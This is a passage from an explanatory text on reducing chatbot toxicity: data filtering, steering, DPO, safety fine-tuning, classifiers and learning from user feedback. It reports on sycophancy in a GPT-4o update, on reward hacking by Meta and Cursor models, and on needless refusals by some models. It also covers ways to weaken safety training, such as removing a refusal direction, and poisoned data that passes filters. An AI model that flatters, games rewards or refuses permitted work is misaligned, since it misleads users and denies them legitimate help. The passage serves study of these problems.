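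The classifiers are part of the cause. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) points out that toxic labels in the classifiers' training data often coincide with African-American English and mentions of minorities. If most comments containing "gay" in such a dataset are insults, a classifier may treat the word as a sign of toxicity and give a high score to a wedding announcement that contains it. The same paper found that models detoxified by other methods wrote worse continuations of text in African-American English, so a detoxified chatbot might serve people who write that way less well.

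Blocklists can skew the data against women more than classifiers do. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on web pages that named well-known people. The blocklist used for C4, which consists of sexual vocabulary, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The Perspective classifier removed 0.13% and 0.11%, respectively. Filters for writing quality removed far more text, and removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women.

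Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters on sentences that mentioned people's gender or origin. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they checked, including a sentence praising two characters, one of them an African-American drag queen. That share may not hold for flagged text in general, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for the filters' disagreement on them.

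Filters also miss toxic text. A model designed to screen chatbot conversations checked about 257,000 sentences that had passed all four filters and flagged 2,948 for toxicity or harmful portrayals of people. Some of these flags were probably false alarms too, since the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that such models flagged.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added 4chan posts, up to 25% of the data. Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

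One was an instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from it. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen's prompts are about minority groups, and those in RealToxicityPrompts, which Welbl and colleagues also used, are openings of web text.

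| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen: no 4chan / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 |
| DPO (preference training) | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 |

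Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after each treatment in the table it was less toxic. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has perpendicular directions, so the directions for some concepts overlap. The overlap between two directions of length 1, v₁ and v₂, is |v₁ · v₂|, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line. If the directions for toxicity and religion overlap by 0.5, shifting the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit along the direction for religion.

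A model trained on more examples of toxicity can represent it as a more distinct direction in its internal activity. In a tiny artificial model, the direction for a rare kind of sequence overlapped less with other directions as researchers added examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers could identify toxic text from the model's internal activity more accurately after the model was trained on 4chan data.

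The 4chan model's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because strong steering harmed that model more. Its loss on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare settings that do similar harm. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, slightly worse than the 13.3 of the strongly steered model without 4chan. On ToxiGen, though, the 4chan model still scored much better, at 8.2 compared with 19.8.

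### Rewriting and labelling

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful document but change how the text presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model of 1.7 billion parameters in *Safety Pretraining*. They gave each document a harm score from 0 to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. Such caution leads to false alarms. One classifier they tested gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation.

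They had a language model rewrite documents that scored 1 to 3. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons written like educational web pages.

Finally, they inserted a warning token at random points in unsafe text. At each step of decoding, the program checks how likely each candidate continuation is to lead to this token and discards the worst half.

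After safety fine-tuning, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. To see whether this would last, the researchers fine-tuned them again on school maths problems and repeated the test.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
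| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, so the improvement came from what the researchers added. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on safe text never learns how to respond to anything else. Some of the gain may have occurred because the refusal dialogues closely resemble the behaviour the test measures. Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The timing of the warning tokens also mattered. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests.

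An experiment with much smaller models had nearly the opposite result. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), deleting the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced bias and slightly hurt performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the benefit came from removing toxicity. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias only a little, perhaps because the rewritten text carried that model's own biases.

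### Do the results conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Welbl's team removed toxic text from C4, while Li's team added toxic text to it, so the "clean" model in Li's study resembles the unfiltered model in Welbl's. Both found that more toxic data makes an untreated model more toxic.

The two teams' results on steering do seem to conflict. Welbl and colleagues also steered some of their models, but used a different method from Li's team. With toxic prompts, the steered model trained on all of C4 produced at least one toxic continuation 76% of the time, compared with 37% for the steered model trained on the most strictly filtered version. So strict filtering still helped after steering, whereas Li's team found that adding toxic text to the training data helped. The difference might come from the steering method or the range of data, and finding out would take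 a single experiment covering the whole range.

*Safety Pretraining* measures compliance with harmful requests rather than toxicity. A model that politely writes a scam email has complied without being toxic, so the same filter could reduce toxicity and increase compliance with harmful requests. Rewriting the training data might also help a model refuse harmful requests without making it much less biased.

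These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and today's assistants are far larger and get much more training after pretraining. For models like those in the studies, a light filter followed by safety training looks better than a very strict filter.

### Harmful data that passes a filter

These filters can catch harmful data only if it looks harmful. In late 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

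Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data (examples that teach a model unwanted behaviour) rather than dilute it. A dataset that seems harmless when developers test it alone may therefore cause harm once they combine it with others. Neither study measured how often this happens in ordinary training, but both are reasons to test the finished model as well as the data.

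### Abuse from users

Filtering changes what a model learns, but users can still give it toxic prompts. Even after the strictest filtering, Welbl's model gave at least one toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts, which implies that at least 1.6% of all its continuations of those prompts were toxic.

Filtering only removes examples, so it can't teach a model to respond well to abuse. This may be why the simple chatbot that Cercas Curry and Rieser trained on filtered data in 2018 still responded badly to abusive messages. Strict filtering can also make abuse harder to recognise. A toxicity classifier built on the internal activity of Welbl's model scored an F1 of 0.78 without filtering and 0.73 after the strictest filtering. Li and colleagues found that their models became better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts in the training data increased.

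Checking the output helped more than filtering the data. Welbl and colleagues had the model trained on unfiltered data generate up to four candidates for each continuation, and used a separate classifier to choose among them. This reduced the 87% figure for toxic prompts to 31%. Adding the strictest data filter reduced it to 8%.

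## What does safety fine-tuning change?

Safety fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples or ratings chosen to make its replies less harmful. Unlike a data filter, it can show the model how to respond to an abusive user. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared this method with data filtering and separate safety classifiers, using Facebook's BlenderBot.

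### Filters, classifiers and trained-in replies

The filtering experiments used only small models, with 400 million parameters, because each test meant pretraining a model from scratch. Deleting examples with unsafe messages left 70% of the Reddit data, and a classifier then flagged 5.8% of the model's replies to Reddit conversations, down from 15.9%. Deleting everything by users who often posted unsafe messages left only 30% of the data, but the classifier still flagged 11.1% of replies, evidently because many otherwise inoffensive people occasionally post something toxic.

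The other methods used a BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. One version had a separate classifier, like the one in the later BlenderBot 3, and changed the subject to a random harmless topic whenever the classifier flagged something.

In another version, the researchers trained this behaviour into the model. They ran the classifier over the fine-tuning data and, wherever it flagged something, replaced the reply with a change of subject. The finished model then needed no separate classifier, which matters for openly released models because anyone who downloads one can leave the classifier out.

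The researchers also paid crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies and collected 5,784 such conversations. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the offensive messages and 13% of the inoffensive ones. Open questions about sensitive topics worked better than swearing, which existing classifiers caught easily. The researchers used most of these conversations to train a better classifier and kept others for testing.

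The table shows how often people judged the replies safe in 180 of the test conversations. The last column shows how often crowdworkers preferred the modified chatbot to the original for a long conversation, so 50% means no difference.

| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies when provoked | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | |
| Change of subject trained in | 75.6% | 46% |
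| The same, using a classifier trained on more data | 78.3% | 49% |
| Separate classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| Separate safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Safety classifier also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, plus the topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% |

The chatbot became significantly less engaging only when it used the topic classifier alone. With that classifier, it changed the subject in 8% of replies in ordinary chats, compared with 0.3% with the classifier trained on provoked conversations. The second classifier had an advantage in the safety test, though, because its training data came from the same kind of conversation as the test.

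Training the chatbot to behave safely worked less well than running the same classifier separately (75.6% against 87.2%). This training could also make it evasive. A version trained this way from the start of pretraining had almost no replies flagged in Reddit conversations, but 97% of its replies there changed the subject.

Changing the subject counts as safe, but it isn't always a good answer. When a user said they made fun of old people, the original BlenderBot agreed that old people were gross. The version with the best safety classifier suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan instead, which neither endorsed the remark nor objected to it.

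### LaMDA

Google's LaMDA (Thoppilan et al., 2022) used one model both to write replies and to judge them. Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with the model and labelled its replies against a list of safety rules. Google then fine-tuned the model to predict these labels. In use, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded those with low safety scores, and picked the one with the highest quality score from the rest.

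Fine-tuning raised the share of safe replies from 88% to 95% in the largest version of Google's LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters. Making the model larger had done little for safety by itself. The share of replies that made sense also rose, from 80% to 92%, but Google had fine-tuned the model for quality as well, so this doesn't rule out that safety training by itself makes replies worse.

### Preference training, step by step

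Labels such as LaMDA's indicate whether a reply is acceptable. Preference training uses comparisons between replies, so it can also teach a model which of two acceptable replies is better. For a prompt x, y_w is the reply the rater chose and y_l is the other one.

In the common version described earlier, a second model gives each reply a score, r. The softmax of two scores simplifies to σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and this is the predicted chance that a rater chooses y_w. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the conversational model to make the average of this quantity as high as possible:

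$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here p is the model's current probability for the reply, and p_ref is its probability before preference training. The second term is the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version, and β sets its strength. Without it, the model might learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

In 2023, a team led by Rafael Rafailov showed that developers can skip both the scoring model and the reinforcement learning. The ideal solution gives each reply a probability proportional to p_ref × exp(r/β). Rearranging this gives the score as β log(p/p_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The constant cancels out in a comparison of two replies, so the model's own probabilities can take the place of the scores. The result is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

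$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose a user has failed a driving test. The chosen reply is sympathetic, and the rejected one is an insult, "Idiots should take the bus." Before training, p equals p_ref for both replies, so the value in brackets is 0, σ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the sympathetic reply's probability and divides the insult's by ten, then at β = 0.1 the value in brackets is 0.1 × (0.69 + 2.30), or 0.30. That raises σ to 57% and lowers the loss to 0.55.

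To raise σ to 90%, training would have to increase the odds of the sympathetic reply over the insult by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The change per token can be much smaller, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the insult were 50 tokens long, making each token 36% less probable would be enough.

The formula has no term for toxicity, so the model learns whatever distinguishes the chosen replies from the rejected ones, which may include length or tone. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even if the sympathetic reply becomes less probable, as long as the insult's probability drops further.

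### What changes inside the model

In 2024, a team led by Andrew Lee examined what DPO changes in a medium-sized GPT-2. Each layer of this model has thousands of units. An active unit adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. They found units that promoted swear words and insults. They then used DPO to train the model on about 24,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its average toxicity score on provoking prompts from 0.45 to 0.21.

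Fine-tuning left the toxic units almost unchanged. Many small adjustments elsewhere in the model shifted its internal state so that these units became active less often. When the researchers made a few of the units easier to activate, the average toxicity score rose to 0.46, slightly above its level before fine-tuning. The training had suppressed the toxic features without removing them, much as unlearning can hide private details that remain recoverable.

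A team led by Yushi Yang later disputed part of this explanation. They found that reduced activity in the toxic units accounted for less than a third of the drop in toxicity. Most of the drop came from small changes in many other units, including some that pushed the model away from toxic text. The findings still don't suggest that DPO erases what the model learned about insults.

Studies of refusals in larger models also suggest that safety training can be shallow. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in the models' internal activity. Removing that direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal usually begins. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless examples, can therefore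 weaken safety training.

None of these studies covered the commercial models of late 2026, whose developers use more varied safety training. Companies' own tests measure how those models behave, but not how the training changed them internally.

### Hate and harassment in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results on difficult conversations based on real ChatGPT use. The table shows the share of replies that an automatic grader rated acceptable under OpenAI's policies.

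| Model | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 70.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 81.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 79.0% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 86.8% |

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.5 scored worse on hate and found that the grader had counted translations of hateful text as failures, even though OpenAI's policies allow them. These translations accounted for the worse score.

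The harassment score of 82.2% comes from a test that OpenAI built around conversations its existing models had handled badly, and ran without the other safeguards in its products. The failure rate of roughly 18% therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT harasses users. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write new final replies to a broad sample of recent conversations. About 0.056% of those replies potentially broke the harassment policy, so the failure rate on the difficult test was more than 300 times as high.

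In July, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 was more than six times as high, but OpenAI had since changed its method and says the two estimates are not comparable. When it simulated both models with the new method, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. The only significant changes were more sexual content and fewer harmful replies about mental health from GPT-5.6 Sol.

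OpenAI also merged hate and harassment into one category in July, so the scores in the table don't continue into later system cards. It found that the GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as earlier ones in every category except gore. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across all the safety tests.

Newer models don't always handle harmful requests better than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. These tests cover many kinds of harm, so they don't measure how often the model gives toxic replies. Safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt, the text a developer places before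 the conversation, improved the results.

### Needless refusals

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on these tests but be useless, including to people with good reasons to ask about abuse, such as a woman who wants a threatening message translated to show the police. Developers therefore also test models on harmless requests that sound sensitive.

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had very low rates of needless refusal on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, and Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of any recent model. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but it handled some harmful ones less well.

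OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental warnings. OpenAI's biology figures, measured on the models without the other safeguards, show how handling harmful requests safely can trade off against answering harmless ones.

| Model | Unsafe replies to severe requests | Harmless requests refused |
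|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Sol gave far fewer unsafe replies than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused more than three times as many harmless requests. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, so a safer model doesn't always refuse more harmless requests.

Refusals can also make a model look more resistant to attack than it is. GPT-6 Luna did much better than earlier models on prompts designed to get around its safety training. OpenAI cautions that some of the model's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

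Developers can reduce needless refusals by making a model more cautious with some users than with others. OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk, which allows the model to be less strict with everyone else. Users flagged by mistake will get more refusals.

### Checking replies at run time

Many products still run separate classifiers alongside the chatbot, like those in the BlenderBot experiment. If a classifier can check only complete replies, the user has to wait for the whole reply before seeing any of it. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems look for patterns across several conversations.

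Toxic replies are rare, so most of the replies a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, 1,000 of them toxic, and a classifier catches 95% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 950 toxic replies and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged replies would be toxic. If toxic replies were as rare as OpenAI estimates harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol to be, under 1% of the flagged replies would be toxic.

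Running a second classifier on the flagged replies would reduce the number of harmless replies flagged. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first classifier's, about 900 toxic replies and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. The two classifiers together would miss about 98 toxic replies, compared with 50 for the first alone. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because two classifiers often make the same mistakes, such as treating a quoted slur as abuse.

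How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the program does next. It can block the reply, write another one or pass the conversation to a different model. BlenderBot changed the subject, which might puzzle someone who had asked an innocent question but was unlikely to stop them from continuing their work.

Classifiers for biology and cybersecurity have caused more disruption. When they block a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators saw Fable 5 refuse about 35% of the long tasks in one test, after science questions triggered the safeguards. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but continued to block riskier work, such as virology.

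The next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch. But Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and said its classifiers would still block some harmless requests.

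## Can a deployed model learn safely from its users?

Paid raters supply much of the data for safety fine-tuning, but a released chatbot can also learn from its users. The company collects conversations and ratings, selects the useful ones, retrains the model, releases the new version, and then repeats the process. Tay, which learned from people's responses, was posting abuse within hours. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches instead of updating it live. Retraining in batches leaves time to remove bad data and test the result.

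The main reason to learn from users is that they expose failures that paid testers miss. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested BlenderBot 3's safety classifier on conversations from the chatbot's public demo. The classifier had F1 scores of 80% to 94% on four existing test sets but only 51% on the demo data. Retraining it on labelled examples from the demo raised that score to 98%, although its score on one of the older sets fell from 86% to 79%. The 51% score exaggerates the classifier's original weakness, because any unsafe replies in the demo data were ones it had missed.

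### Who gives feedback

Users rarely rate replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In BlenderBot 3's demo, 31% of users rated something, but they rated fewer than 5% of the chatbot's replies.

What users write next can also show whether they were satisfied. In the Google study, a language model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, and its labels matched human judgments for 75% of a sample. Satisfied users mostly continued the conversation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may like a reply without copying it, and that some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction. For example, users are more likely to copy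 a recipe than the answer to "What year is it?"

Ratings also reflect what users believe. Someone who gives a thumbs up to a convincing but invented court case is rewarding a hallucination.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from users' comments. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of comments in training helped with short benchmark questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that automatic judges miss some of the benefit. They had models revise replies from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. A large model resolved the complaint 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

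When only the revision made with the comment resolved the complaint, a judge model preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. This evidence is limited because the program that decided whether a complaint was resolved agreed only weakly with a human checker on the real conversations (0.24, where 0 is chance). The experiment also tested revisions of single replies, not lasting changes from training.

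### Separating helpful users from trolls

Xu and colleagues estimate that about 30% of participants in BlenderBot 3's demo sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. Hostility also depended on publicity. A small pre-release trial that recruited people through advertisements drew far fewer hostile conversations.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to learn from a crowd that includes trolls, people who deliberately supply bad examples. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using about 200 messages labelled by simulated users. Half of the users were honest and half were trolls.

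To find bad labels, the researchers split the data into parts. They trained a model on all but one part, used it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. One method deleted every message whose label disagreed with the prediction. Another deleted everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, and a third combined the two. The table shows the final classifier's error rate for three kinds of troll.

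| Filtering method | Gives the wrong label 80% of the time | Labels everything safe | Sends only subtle unsafe messages, all labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Single messages | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Whole users | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Whole users, then single messages | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Deleting all of a troll's data also discards any correct labels the troll gave. The combined method can use a more lenient threshold for removing users because it checks the remaining messages individually.

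None of these filters worked against trolls who sent only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. One likely reason is that the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind.

A softer method gives each message a trust score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here f(x) measures how trustworthy the message looks on its own, g is the average score of the same user's other messages, and α sets how much weight each gets. Suppose two users each send a message that scores 0.6, and α is 0.5. If the first user's other messages average 0.9 and the second's average 0.2, the combined scores are 0.75 and 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, the program would keep the first user's message and delete the second's.

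On 527 real messages from the BlenderBot 3 demo, this method identified poor messages better than judging each one separately. But it needs several messages from each person, so a troll who opened a new account for every message would be harder to catch.

### BlenderBot 3x

Meta then trained a new model, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations from the demo. Xu and colleagues first built a scoring model to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad. It was 80.7% accurate when trained only on users' ratings, and 82.0% after they removed unreliable users. When trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels instead, it was 88.8% accurate, even though there were roughly four times as many user ratings. Training on both raised accuracy to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test examples, which probably favoured the model trained on their labels.

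The researchers compared several ways of training a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot on the conversations. They used ordinary training for good replies and Cringe loss for bad ones. Cringe loss compares each token of a bad reply with another likely token and trains the model to prefer the alternative.

| Added to the training data | Replies the scoring model rated good | Word overlap with experts' preferred replies (F1) |
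|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All messages from users | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All replies from the chatbot | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies that users had rated | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Replies labelled by a model trained on user ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Replies labelled by the full scoring model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training the chatbot to copy its users made it worse, and the few replies they had rated were of little use alone. The ratings became more useful when the scoring model extended them to all the other replies. The percentages in the last two rows overstate the improvement, because the same scoring model chose the training examples and marked the results. Word overlap, a more independent measure, improved much less.

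The full-size BlenderBot 3x had 175 billion parameters and went through three rounds of training. The researchers added handwritten rules to catch repeated phrases, which the scoring model had been missing. In conversations without unsafe messages, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Demo users liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

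The first round of training with the scoring model improved the small model's replies but made them less safe in the most hostile conversations, where the share rated safe by a safety classifier fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues then trained the small model to change the subject in unsafe conversations. With one fixed message, 99.4% of its replies were safe, but it used the message so often that only 39.7% of its replies counted as good. Varying the message and discouraging its use in harmless conversations raised the share of good replies to 90.4%, while 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were still safe.

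### The GPT-4o update

Ratings given in good faith can also train a model to behave badly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

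OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

The weight given to user approval can determine whether a model is rewarded more for honesty or flattery. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the honest reply gets the higher reward, 7.4 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering reply does, 7 to 6.5.

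OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well.

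By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour, including hallucination, block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

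Users may also approve of replies that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory, or lead users to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs up more often than average. Most users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs validated by Claude still held them, so they had little reason to mark the replies down.

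### Learning from live products

Meta has since applied the cycle on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these after the public launch in July 2024 and compared new versions with existing ones in week-long trials on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much they engaged with them.

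Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, Meta's scoring model rated this version's replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. On internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. The researchers concluded that the training had exploited weaknesses in the scoring model, and they now aim to keep such rates below 65%.

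Meta's researchers also found that thumbs-up ratings made a poor direct reward. Users often skipped rating a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so training on the ratings would teach a model to ask fewer questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when replies often contain thanks and good wishes, so the ratings would reward flattery. Meta therefore used predicted ratings only to help select training examples.

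Real conversations helped Meta reduce repetition. Its researchers identified prompts that caused loops and changed the training to discourage them, which cut the rate of loops in live use by 57.8%. Removing overused phrases from the training data reduced their frequency by 60%. But models can also copy patterns from old conversations. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the model was copying them from earlier messages, even though the scoring model could not detect emojis.

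Nie and colleagues measured success mainly by engagement, which does not show whether the characters were more truthful or better for their users. The coding company Cursor can use a more concrete signal, which is whether programmers keep the changes its model makes. In a trial of a model trained on live use, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Cursor warns that models learn to earn rewards without doing better work, such as by splitting code into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity score.

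### Leaks caused by other contributors

When a model is trained on data from many users, one user can also put the others' privacy at risk. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) found that a malicious contributor can make a fine-tuned model leak more of other people's data. The risk to one person's messages therefore depends partly on who else contributes, which that person can neither see nor control.
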